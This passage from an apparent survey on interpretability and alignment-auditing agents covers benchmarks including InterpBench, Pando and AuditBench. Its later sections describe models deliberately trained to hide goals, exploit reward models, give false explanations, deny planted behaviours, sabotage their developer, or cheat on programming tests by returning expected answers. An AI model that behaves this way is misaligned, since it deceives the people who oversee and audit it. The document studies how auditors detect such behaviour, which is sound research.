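| SAIA | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Five targets of each kind is a very small sample, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. When a target needs both attributes, an incomplete answer fails SAIA's test. If SAIA has found only "wooden", many of its pictures of wooden benches will be set in parks and score low, so it will have to look again. When either attribute is enough, every wooden bench scores high and metal benches score low unless they are on a beach, so the incomplete answer passes and SAIA stops. Li and colleagues also suspect that stopping after one attribute is the cause.

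That can't be the whole explanation, because SAIA found neither attribute in three of the five "either" cases. For the bench recogniser, it reported a preference for "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings". The high-scoring benches did not all share one planted attribute, and SAIA seems to have picked up something that only tends to accompany wood.

### Reliance learned in training

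All of these targets have a fault that someone wrote as a rule. Researchers can also plant a fault through the training data, so that the network learns it. MIT CSAIL trained a small classifier on pictures of four dog breeds, where each breed tended to appear against a particular background. MAIA then examined 50 of the classifier's neurons and judged that 22 of them responded to a single breed whatever the background. MIT CSAIL fitted a new final step that used only those 22. On test pictures with different pairings of breed and background, accuracy rose from 73.1% to 83.7%. A standard statistical method that chose 22 neurons from the same skewed data reached 75.7%. MAIA's judgements were clearly useful, but nobody could check whether each one was right, because the researchers had planted the correlation without knowing which neurons would learn it.

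*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a way to control how strong the learned fault is. The researchers made 17 versions of a training set, adding a coloured square to the corner of between 0% and 100% of the dog pictures, and trained the same small network from scratch on each version. They could put the square on pictures of ships to see how far each network relied on it. They used the networks to test a method for tracing predictions back to training images, but the networks would also make a good testbed for agents because their fault is both known and learned.

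Newer vision labellers are sometimes tested on real neurons instead of planted targets. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) scored *LINE* by how well its labels predicted real neurons' activations. LINE replaces the agent's free choice of experiments with a fixed loop. A small language model proposes a concept, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the loop ranks the concept by the neuron's average activation. For one neuron, the loop started from "pool table" and found that "weightlifting" activated it more strongly.

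## Can agents explain circuits built from a known program?

Transformers compiled from short programs contain known circuits for an agent to explain, whereas FIND's functions and MAIA's artificial neurons have known behaviour but no circuits. Researchers use these compiled transformers as templates for training more natural-looking ones that do the same steps in the same places. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested agents on 84 transformers made this way. The best agent worked out the overall task in 83% of them, but it was much less reliable at explaining what individual components do.

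### From a program to a transformer

RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, is a small programming language whose operations match what a transformer can do. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced it as a way to write transformer algorithms in a few lines. Every variable is a sequence with one value per token, and a program starts with two of them, the tokens and their positions. Some operations change each value separately, as an MLP layer does. To move information between positions, a program uses "select", which marks the positions that each position should read from, and "aggregate", which averages the values there. Together they act as an attention head.

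The program below returns, at every position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

```
is_x     = (tokens == "x")
earlier  = select(indices, indices, <=)
fraction = aggregate(earlier, is_x)
```

The first line puts a 1 at every "x" and a 0 everywhere else. The second makes each position read from itself and all earlier positions, and the third averages the 1s and 0s found there. On the input "x a c x" this gives:

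| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| fraction | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

People chose this program, but small transformers sometimes learn similar ones. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) recovered short RASP-like programs from small models that had learned algorithmic tasks through ordinary training.

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, the compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Tracr first works out which operations depend on which, and what values each variable can take. It converts each operation into an MLP layer or an attention head from a library of hand-designed parts, and orders these so that each comes after the ones it depends on. Then it gives each variable a separate part of the residual stream and fills in the weights.

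For the running-fraction program, the compiled residual stream holds 14 numbers per token. Twelve encode the input, one holds `is_x` and one holds the fraction. The first MLP layer writes `is_x`, and an attention head in the next layer reads it and writes the fraction. The other two layers do nothing and are there because the architecture has to alternate attention and MLP layers.

The mechanism of a compiled transformer is fully known, but it is too easy to read. Most of the weights are zero and every variable has its own slot, so an agent could find `is_x` by printing the residual stream. Lindner and colleagues warned that a method might exploit this simple structure, and that success on compiled models is only a minimum requirement.

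They also tried to make the models more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. A compressed sorting model still sorted almost perfectly, but it stored each token's destination as a single number, where the compiled model had used a separate slot for every possible destination. The compiler's labels therefore no longer described the compressed model exactly.

### Retraining without losing the circuit

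In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) dealt with this by training a new transformer and testing throughout training that each component does its assigned job. They call the method strict interchange intervention training. An interchange intervention, or activation patching, copies activations from a run on one input (the source) into a run on another (the base).

The new transformer has more attention heads than the program needs. The researchers match each working head in the compiled model to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new one, and each working MLP layer to the MLP layer at the same depth. In the running-fraction model, they assign the `is_x` computation to the first MLP layer and the averaging to one of the four heads in the second layer, and they assign nothing to the remaining components.

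Write *C* for the compiled model and *N* for the new one, and let *N*(*b*; *U* ← *s*) be the new model's output on base input *b* when component *U* has the activation it would have on source *s*. Training reduces a weighted sum of three errors:

matching error: the difference between *C*(*b*; *V* ← *s*) and *N*(*b*; *V*′ ← *s*), where *V*′ is the component assigned to do *V*'s job;

strictness error: the difference between *N*(*b*; *U* ← *s*) and the correct output for *b*, where *U* has no job;

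behaviour error: the difference between *N*(*b*) and the correct output for *b*.

Suppose the base is "x a c x" and the source is "a x x x". If the compiled model runs on the base but receives the source's `is_x` values, 0, 1, 1, 1, it returns 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4. The new model must return the same four numbers when it runs on the base with its first MLP layer's activation taken from the source, so that layer must encode which tokens are "x". If the swap is made at a head with no role in the circuit, the output must stay at the base's own values, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

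Gupta and colleagues added the strictness error to an older method. Without it, training never intervenes on the unassigned components, so they can contribute to the output. The researchers trained models with the older method for comparison and found that components outside the intended circuit often affected the output.

The new weights look much more natural. Gupta and colleagues compared the spread of weights in different versions of the running-fraction model with that in an ordinarily trained transformer, using a measure on which 0 means identical. The compiled version scored 6.87, and the retrained version scored 0.16.

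The circuit is not perfectly isolated. In the running-fraction model, swapping either assigned component always changed the output, but swapping an unassigned one also changed it up to 9% of the time. When the researchers replaced all the unassigned components with their average activations, the output was never within 0.05 of the correct value and was within 0.25 about 84% of the time, a loose standard for a fraction between 0 and 1. Most models that output categories did better, keeping 63% to 100% of their accuracy. Gupta and colleagues point out that replacing so many activations together can push any network into states it never encountered in training.

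Training also determines only each attention head's output, not how the head's internal parts produce it. The answer key is therefore more reliable about what a component contributes than about how it does so.

InterpBench contains 86 models, 84 of them from RASP programs. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) found that 48 of the 84 have the same circuit as one of eight others and that one released model is defective, which leaves about 35 distinct circuits. Two models can share a circuit and still do different tasks, since squaring every number and cubing every number can both take a single MLP layer. When Tan and colleagues applied InterpBench's training method to 30 more programs, 21 of the resulting transformers failed to reproduce their program's behaviour.

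### What the agent has to explain

The models in InterpBench were made for testing algorithms that locate circuits, and these algorithms now do fairly well on such models. Tan and colleagues trained a network to score every connection in a transformer. In a typical model outside its training set, the network ranked a connection in the circuit above one outside the circuit about 95% of the time. Researchers still mostly work out by hand what the located components do.

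Khan and colleagues built AgenticInterpBench to test that step. It uses InterpBench's 84 program-based models and leaves out the other two, which implement a circuit so well known that an agent might remember its explanation. For each model, the agent receives a list of the circuit's components and up to five input-output examples. It has white-box access to the model but never sees the program. It must give each component a role tag and a short description, then describe the task the whole circuit performs.

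The researchers wrote the reference answers by tracing each component back to the line of RASP it implements. There are 163 components, an average of just under two per circuit, with five possible tags:

| Tag | What the component does | Type | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | Changes each position's value separately, for example by squaring it | MLP layer | 72 |
| Combiner | Merges two or more earlier results | MLP layer | 33 |
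| Indicator | Detects whether a token has some property | MLP layer | 15 |
| Aggregator | Summarises several positions, for example as a count | Attention head | 32 |
| Router | Copies a value from one position to another | Attention head | 11 |

In the running-fraction model, the first MLP layer is an indicator and the head in the second layer is an aggregator.

### HyVE on the running-fraction circuit

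Khan and colleagues' agent, HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), studies one component at a time. It first plans what to observe, writes Python code to collect the activations, and summarises the results. It then proposes a hypothesis and designs a causal intervention that should support or refute it. HyVE is instructed to treat an ambiguous result as a refutation. A refuted hypothesis goes back into the prompt and the agent proposes another, up to three in total. If none is supported, HyVE keeps the latest one as a tentative explanation.

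HyVE sees the five tags only after it has studied every component, so the tags can't influence its hypotheses. It then picks a tag for each component, writes the descriptions and works out the overall task.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the backbone, HyVE correctly tagged the first MLP layer of the running-fraction model as an indicator and correctly described the overall task. It recorded the layer's output on different tokens and found that the output for "x" differed from the others by about 2.65, while the others differed among themselves by at most 0.07. It hypothesised that the layer detects "x" and tested this by replacing the layer's output on an "x" with its output on another token, then doing the reverse. The model's predictions shifted by 97% and 99% of the full effect, almost as if the token itself had changed.

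The attention head was harder to explain. One HyVE description was right that the head collects the `is_x` signals from earlier positions to compute the running fraction, but wrong that it attends more strongly to the "x" positions. In the program, the head attends equally to every position so far. Khan and colleagues marked the description partly correct.

The validation plan for this head couldn't have caught the mistake. The plan was to replace the head's output with its average and check whether the damage varied with the fraction of "x" tokens. That would show that the head matters to the calculation, but the result would be much the same whether or not attention was equal. Checking the attention weights for the last token of "x a c x" would have been more useful, since equal attention would put a weight of 1/4 on each token. Arithmetic also counts against the agent's version, because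 if the head averaged the 1s and 0s but gave each "x" double weight, its answer at the last position would be 4/6 instead of 1/2.

### How well the four backbones did

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role tags | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Description quality (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task descriptions | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
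| Code runs without an error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

Two judge models scored each component description as 0 (wrong), 0.5 (partly correct) or 1 (correct), and the lower score counted.

The tag scores are less impressive than they look, because an agent could get 104 of the 163 tags (64%) right without running any experiments, by calling every MLP layer a mapper and every attention head an aggregator. Qwen barely beats that baseline, and Claude's 79% is a modest improvement on it. The descriptions are a better test of understanding, and even Gemini's average score on them is only slightly above "partly correct".

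Gemini's high score on task descriptions (83%) doesn't show that the agent worked out the task from the circuit. Many of the tasks, such as tripling every number, are easy to guess from a few inputs and outputs. HyVE's instructions also tell it to trust the examples if they conflict with its account of the components. It can therefore misunderstand a component and still describe the task correctly from the examples, much as a FIND agent could without seeing any internals. Claude Code, a general coding agent tested for comparison, sometimes skipped the circuit and inferred the task from the examples.

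No backbone was best at everything. In three repeat runs on 31 of the circuits, Claude again ranked first on tags and Gemini ranked first on both kinds of description. Gemini also cost less, at about $0.40 per circuit against $1.76 for Claude.

### Where the process breaks

Khan and colleagues examined 17 components from 10 of the tasks by hand to find out which stage fails. They scored each hypothesis from 0 to 2 for how well the agent's own observations supported it, and each validation plan from 0 to 2 for how well it tested the hypothesis.

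| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis supported by observations | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.41 |
| Plan tests the hypothesis | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The observations fully supported 16 of the 17 hypotheses from each of the three stronger backbones. A supported hypothesis can still be wrong, but these agents were not making things up the way the Llama-2 agents did in FIND. Only 7 of Qwen's hypotheses were fully supported, because it often added details it had no evidence for, such as specific functions for single neurons.

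The plans were worse, and most often they tested only part of the claim. In a model that flags spam keywords, one agent saw that an MLP layer was strongly active and that a few neurons dominated. It hypothesised that the layer detects spam patterns by gathering features from earlier tokens, when in fact the layer only recognises each keyword. The agent planned to change the layer's output at spam words, ablate one neuron and look for a drop in performance. A drop would show that the layer helps to detect spam, but would give no evidence that it uses earlier tokens.

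Another plan did not test its hypothesis. The model multiplied each number by the length of the sequence, and the agent hypothesised that an MLP layer applied a non-linear transformation to each token. It then proposed ablating the layer's most active neurons, which would show whether those neurons mattered but nothing about the transformation. Judging plans is fairly subjective, and the two human raters agreed much less on plans than on the final descriptions, so the smaller gaps between backbones may not be meaningful.

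GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52% of its code runs finished without an error, compared with 93% for Claude, whose plans were weaker. Common errors included arrays of the wrong shape, misused library functions, and positions off by one because the agent forgot the marker that opens every sequence. Some programs ran their experiment but never stored the output where HyVE could find it. The success rate accounts only for crashes and similar errors, so code that ran but tested the wrong thing may still count as successful.

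HyVE allows up to five attempts at running code in each stage, after which the agent must decide with the evidence it has. A bug can therefore use up one of the three rounds even when the hypothesis is right, and the agent may replace a good explanation with a worse one. GPT-5.4 left more components unresolved than Claude or Gemini, which probably helps explain why its descriptions were worse despite its better plans. Claude settled on a supported hypothesis most often, but passing a weak test is weaker evidence that a hypothesis is right. Gemini was in between on both planning and coding, and its explanations scored highest overall.

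Khan and colleagues suggest giving agents more restrictive helper functions, to leave fewer ways to get the code wrong. That would probably help GPT-5.4 most. Claude's code already runs, so Claude would gain more from help designing tests that a wrong hypothesis would fail.

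## Can agents find rules and behaviours trained into language models?

A language model, unlike a compiled transformer, can answer questions about itself, so an agent may get the right answer just by asking. Two testbeds from 2026 handle this differently. Pando plants an exact rule and controls whether the model explains it truthfully. AuditBench plants a broader behaviour, such as flattering users, and trains the model not to disclose it.

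### A decision tree inside a language model

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, to make yes-or-no decisions. Some copies decide whether to buy a car, others whether to watch a film, and others whether to violate a safety policy. Every input has five fields with two possible values, such as black or white, and five numeric fields, such as a price.

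The planted rule is a random decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer leads to the next question. A tree of depth *d* (from 1 to 4) uses *d* of the ten fields, and every route through it tests all *d* fields. Thresholds can differ between routes, and the final yes-or-no answers are random but roughly balanced. The researchers kept a model only if its outputs matched its tree's on more than 95% of new inputs.

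Here is a small invented tree of depth 2 for cars:

```
New car:    up to $50,000 → yes    above → no
Used car:   up to $60,000 → no     above → yes
```

A taste for expensive used cars is odd, but random trees often are. Suppose an agent sees four of the model's decisions:

| Condition | Price | Colour | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | $30,000 | Black | Yes |
| New | $80,000 | White | No |
| Used | $20,000 | White | No |
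| Used | $90,000 | Black | Yes |

The agent would probably conclude that the model buys black cars. That rule is simpler than the true one and fits every row, but it fails on a new white car at $25,000, which the model buys. If a tool showed that condition and price affect the decision and colour doesn't, the agent could find the real pattern, but it still wouldn't know the thresholds. The limit for new cars could be anywhere between $30,000 and $80,000, so the agent would have to guess whether the model buys a new car at $60,000.

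In the real test, the agent gets ten random inputs with the model's decisions and, in some conditions, the output of one interpretability tool on the same inputs. GPT-5.1 writes a rule, and GPT-4.1 applies it to 90 other inputs. The agent never chooses an input, so Pando tests only how well the agent uses the evidence it is given.

Ten examples are too few for the deepest trees, because a tree of depth 4 has 16 routes and at least six of them have no example. If all routes are equally common, an agent that knows every question in the tree but has to guess on routes it hasn't seen will get about 74% of new decisions right. The same calculation gives 87% at depth 3, 97% at depth 2 and nearly 100% at depth 1.

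### Controlling what the model says about itself

If an agent with an SAE tool discovers a model's hidden rule, the tool may have helped, or the agent might have found the rule without it by asking the model. Zhong and colleagues call this problem the elicitation confounder and built Pando to remove it.

A third of the models learned to give a faithful reason after each decision, such as "yes, because oversight is low, logging is off and risk is above 70". Another third learned to give a false reason. They still decide by the true rule, but explain the decision with a second tree that uses none of the true rule's fields. The rest learned to give only decisions. To get a reason from a model, the scaffold begins the model's reply with its decision and the word "because", then lets the model write ten more tokens.

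A short proof shows when a white-box tool could help at all. Let *A* be the best accuracy anyone could reach from the ten decisions and the model's explanation, and let *A*⁺ be the best accuracy with the tool's output as well. Then

0 ≤ *A*⁺ − *A* ≤ √(½ *I*),

where *I* is the information that the tool's output adds about the model's next decision, given everything else the agent has. If the explanation already reveals the whole rule, *I* is zero and no tool can help. Above zero the bound is loose. A gain of 5 percentage points needs an *I* of only 0.005 nats (a unit of information), less than 1% of what a balanced yes-or-no answer contains.

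### Which tools improved the predictions

The table shows the percentage of new decisions that each agent predicted correctly, averaged over the four depths. The 90% margins of error are about 2 points.

| Extra information | Model gives no reason | Faithful reason | False reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
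| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Reading the model's explanation worked best when the explanation was true. Ten tokens is probably too short for a reason that involves three or four fields, so a longer explanation might have worked even better. When the explanation was false, the agent scored lower than it did with the ten decisions alone, and it named the false tree's fields more often than chance.

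Only the two gradient methods helped when the model's explanation was missing or false. Here, a gradient measures how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if one part of its internal representation of a field, such as "Used", changed slightly. Adding up these effects gives each field a score. Relevance patching does a similar calculation but modifies the rules for passing the effect back through the layers.

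The other tools mostly detected that a field was present. A model that reads "a black BMW" represents the colour whether or not colour affects its decision, so the logit lens may show words about colour either way. Zhong and colleagues measured this on 80 of the car models, using the five two-valued fields. With relevance patching, the identity of the field explained 3% of the variation in scores, and whether the field was in the rule explained a further 56%. With the logit lens, the figures were 47% and 2%. Scores based on SAE features distinguished fields in the rule from other fields no better than chance.

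Relevance patching helped the agent much more with finding the right fields than with predicting decisions. At depth 4, about 81% of the fields the agent named were in the rule, compared with 50% when it had no tool. It still named fewer than half of the fields that mattered and often had the thresholds wrong, so its accuracy at predicting decisions was 61%, compared with 57% without the tool. The accuracy gap was wider at depth 2, where the agent scored 90% with relevance patching and 84% without. The gap also widened when the agent had three example decisions instead of ten, to about 10 points when the model gave no reason or a false one.

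These gains look smaller when compared with the results of a program that used no language model and had no access to the target's internals. The program generated 200,000 random trees, discarded those that disagreed with the ten decisions and took a vote among the rest. It scored 77.1% when the models gave no reason and 78.5% when they gave false ones, which is 0.2 points below relevance patching. The program had an advantage because it considered only trees, and the rule was a tree. Even so, GPT-5.1 evidently left a good deal of information in the ten decisions unused, and some of the gain from gradients may have made up for that.

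Zhong and colleagues also had Claude Code spend about 25 hours and $600 trying 78 variants in search of a better agent. The best variant scored 82.7% on the car models used to develop it, compared with 80.7% for relevance patching. It gained about a point on the other decisions and on models with false reasons. The improvements came from using gradients, prompts and candidate rules more carefully, and no variant found a new kind of evidence inside the models.

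### One hidden goal and many investigators

The agent knows a decision tree's ten possible fields and that its output is yes or no. People who check a model before its release have no such list of fields. They want to know whether the model has hidden or unintended behaviour of any kind, and they call this work alignment auditing.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) introduced three agents for alignment auditing. Anthropic tested the first, an investigator, on a model from an earlier exercise with human teams, described in its paper *Auditing hidden objectives*. One group of researchers had trained a defect into the model, and four teams tried to find it without being told what it was. The defect was a goal of pleasing reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model had learned to exploit reward models' systematic errors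 and showed 52 odd habits as a result, including putting chocolate in recipes. To win, a team had to identify the goal behind the habits, and three of the four did.

The investigator could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one transcript, interpretability results led it to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and it confirmed this with a few prompts. Finding a habit was much easier than finding the model's goal, which a single investigator did in 13% of runs. The investigator tended to fixate on its early hypotheses.

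Anthropic then ran many investigators in parallel and had an outer agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Separate runs begin with different ideas, so a wrong first guess in one doesn't affect the others. If ten investigators each had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed 75% of the time. If an outer agent combining ten reports succeeded only 42% of the time, either the runs shared mistakes or the agent failed to recognise some of the right answers.

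The 13% and 42% figures may both be a little high, because Anthropic developed the investigator on the same model it used for the test. The two tools that mattered most, interpretability and training-data search, also require access that an outside auditor may not have.

The other two agents had easier tasks. One builds a test for a behaviour that a researcher has already described, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. The other holds hundreds of conversations with a model, looking for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many transcripts it flagged.

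### Fifty-six models that won't admit it

Testing a tool on a single target can't show whether it works in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger open model than Pando's, and made four versions of each. Some behaviours, such as flattery or trying to form an emotional bond with the user, appear in nearly every conversation. Others appear only in certain contexts. One model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers.

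The four versions come from two choices about training. The researchers planted a behaviour by training the model either on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. The documents were about evaluations of a fictional model called PRISM-4, and the target plays the part of PRISM-4 during the audit.

At this stage, many models would confess to the behaviour when pressed. Sheshadri and colleagues report that models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on conversations on about 9%. They therefore wrote prompts that drew out confessions, had a language model rewrite the replies to remove the confessions, and trained the target models on the rewritten replies. A stricter version also penalised the original confessions, and it made the target models harder to audit.

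The stricter training also accidentally taught some targets to invent the user's response after finishing their own answer. About 11% of its training examples had a user's message where the model's reply should have been. After a scan of 11,060 audit transcripts revealed the fault, Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the models and reran every experiment. In the worst-affected model, the rate of invented messages fell from 66.3% to 0.6% on a set of test prompts.

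### What the investigator found

The investigator in AuditBench runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always chat with the target and set the target's instructions, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it submits ten guesses, and it succeeds if a judge model marks any of them as describing the planted behaviour. This is a generous test, since an agent can succeed with nine wrong guesses.

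Three of the extra tools are black-box ways to get text from the target that it wouldn't produce in ordinary chat. Prefilling forces the reply to begin with chosen words, such as "My hidden goal is to". User sampling makes the target write the next user message instead of a reply. Text completion gives it plain text to continue, with no chat format.

Each of these tools also has a scaffolded version, in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs the target on all of them and returns the results together. The investigator only has to call the tool, and can include a hint about what to look for.

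| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The same three tools were useless when the investigator had to write its own prompts, but they were the best available when a helper wrote the prompts.

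The way the researchers planted the behaviour made just as much difference. Scaffolded text completion succeeded on 86.6% of runs with document-trained models after the milder training against confession, and on 82.6% after the stricter kind. Its overall average was 58.0%, which implies that it succeeded on only about 31% of runs with models trained on conversations. A model trained on thousands of documents about PRISM-4 may well produce something similar when it continues a plain text. The tool therefore seems to work partly by recovering the training data, which is much less useful when the data only demonstrates the behaviour instead of describing it.

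White-box tools helped mainly on the easiest targets. On document-trained models with the milder training, the five white-box tools averaged a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On the equivalent models trained on conversations, they made almost no difference. After the stricter training, they did 3.5 to 3.8 points worse than chat alone. In the hardest group, which combined conversations with the stricter training, nine of the 12 tools lowered the success rate and none raised it by more than 2.1 points.

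Effects on single behaviours were sometimes much larger than the averages. One model argues against AI regulation, but only when the conversation turns to specific laws. On the easiest version, the investigator found this in one of 16 runs with chat alone. With SAE features, it succeeded in eight, because features about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask the right questions. But it succeeded in 15 with scaffolded prefilling or scaffolded text completion, so looking at the model's internals wasn't the most effective method even for this behaviour.

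With scaffolded user sampling, the investigator identified the model's favouritism towards Anthropic researchers in at least 14 of 16 runs on each of the two milder versions, which it did not manage with any white-box tool. The model had been trained on conversations with these researchers, so when it generated user messages, it wrote as fictional Anthropic employees. The investigator then compared how the model treated users from different AI companies.

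### The tool-to-agent gap

Before running full investigations, Sheshadri and colleagues tested each tool alone. They ran it on a target and asked a judge model, which knew the planted behaviour, whether the output contained strong evidence of it. They also gave the tool's whole output to Claude Haiku 4.5 and asked for ten guesses at the behaviour. Tools that did well in these tests often failed to help the investigator. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three causes.

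Sometimes the investigator barely uses the tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never used it. With plain text completion, it succeeded only about 15% of the time on behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably revealed in document-trained models. When it had prefilling, it often made the target begin its response with words the target would probably have chosen anyway. The scaffolded tools changed who wrote the prompts and how many there were but kept the same basic technique, so their success is good evidence for this explanation.

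Tools can also distract investigators from the planted behaviours. Petri searches for worrying behaviour in long conversations, and its standard scenarios mostly involve opportunities for sabotage. Investigators that read its summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviours. They found the model that defers to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but found the animal-welfare model in only 37, compared with 60. Steering the target towards honesty did more damage, because steered models often produced false confessions of misbehaviour, which the investigator then followed up.

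In other runs, the investigator had the evidence but didn't see what it meant. One target cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The SAE tool showed related features, about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for the cheat. Another target becomes increasingly peppy over a conversation. Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm, but the investigator reported sycophancy. GPT-4 made a similar mistake with the tanh function in FIND.

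A judge that has read the answer only has to recognise evidence for a known behaviour, which is easier than working out the behaviour from the evidence. So part of the gap comes from how generous the standalone test is. The backbone probably matters too, since a stronger model than Haiku 4.5 might need less help writing prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the choice of scaffold may matter less as agents improve, but their main results use only one backbone, so they can't show how much of the gap would remain with a stronger one.

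### Asking another model to read the activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. An investigator can ask it what the target's activations represent at a particular word, whereas SAE features and logit-lens tokens come as long lists that an agent has to interpret. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) found in *Activation Oracles* that oracles matched or beat earlier interpretability methods on auditing tasks. The oracles could also recover information that fine-tuning had put into a model and that appeared nowhere in the model's input text.

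AuditBench tested whether an oracle helps an agent run a whole investigation. Its tool ran the target model on 50 general prompts and asked the oracle about each token five times. This tool and a form of steering derived from prefilled confessions were the two strongest white-box tools, and each beat chat alone on eight of the 14 behaviours. On the easiest version of the model that opposes AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with the oracle, up from one of 16. But the oracle's answers were sometimes too vague or noisy to follow up, and scaffolded black-box tools did better overall.

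An oracle can also be wrong in ways that are hard for an agent to notice. *Activation Oracles* used models with a secret word planted in them, and later studies have used similar targets to test the oracles. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) is about oracles that lose the ability to report particular concepts after further fine-tuning. An agent relying on one of these oracles could conclude that a concept was absent because the oracle didn't report it. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) looks at whether an auditor can use an oracle's confidence to identify bad answers. A well-calibrated score would let the auditor set aside doubtful answers, but some confident answers would still be wrong.

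Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, and researchers have those for only a narrow range of facts about activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoided this with a pair of models. One turns an activation *h* into a passage of text *z*, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training reduces the average of

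‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²,

where *R*(*z*) is the rebuilt activation. The text has to carry enough information for the second model to do its job, so nobody needs to supply a correct description. Nothing in the formula requires the text to be true or even readable, and the descriptions do contain inventions. They might name a particular king when the passage mentions only his dynasty. The theme is usually right, and a claim that recurs across neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true than one that appears once, which gives an agent a rough way to filter what it reads.

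Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried the method on the model with the hidden goal of pleasing reward models, in this case a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, according to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*. Agents with the new tool found the goal in 12% to 15% of runs without seeing the target's training data, which the 2025 investigator had relied on. Agents with other interpretability tools but no training data succeeded in less than 3% of runs.

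### Targets with nothing to find

Every model in Pando and AuditBench has something planted in it, so an agent that always reports a problem is never penalised for it. Testing for false alarms requires clean models too. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a person working with an auditing agent three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two benign ones. The person and agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the benign models.

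The sabotaging models were not trained to conceal their behaviour, so they are easier to audit than AuditBench's models. Two clean models are too few to estimate how often an audit raises a false alarm. The person's judgement may also have filtered out mistakes that the agent would have reported working alone.

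## How is an explanation scored against a known mechanism?

An agent's success rate depends on how its explanations are scored. GPT-4's explanations of FIND's string functions succeeded 23% of the time when Schwettmann and colleagues ran them as code, and 82% of the time when a judge model used them to pick out a matching example. This gap is much wider than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on either measure.

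### Running the explanation as code

If the explanation is a program, nobody has to judge its wording. For a numeric function, FIND runs the agent's code *g* and the hidden function *f* on inputs from −128 to 128 and computes

error = E[(*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))²] / E[*f*(*x*)²],

where E means the average over those inputs. An error below 0.1 counts as success.

GPT-4's account of the tanh function shows how inaccurate an explanation can be and still pass. The true function falls from 9.7 to 0.7 around *x* = 5.7. GPT-4's code returns 9.7 for *x* up to −6, 9.7 − 9((*x* + 6)/6)² between −6 and 0, and 0.7 above 0. The table gives the area under the squared difference between the two functions.

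| Inputs | True function | GPT-4's code | Area of squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −128 to −6 | 9.7 | 9.7 | 0 |
| −6 to 0 | 9.7 | falls from 9.7 to 0.7 | 97 |
| 0 to 128 | falls from 9.7 to 0.7 around 5.7 | 0.7 | 424 |

The total is 521. The area under *f*² is about 12,602, nearly all of it from the long stretch where the function is 9.7. The error is therefore 521/12,602, or 0.041. This passes comfortably, although GPT-4 put the middle of the drop more than 7 units too far left. A plain step from 9.7 to 0.7 could be misplaced by 15 units and still pass.

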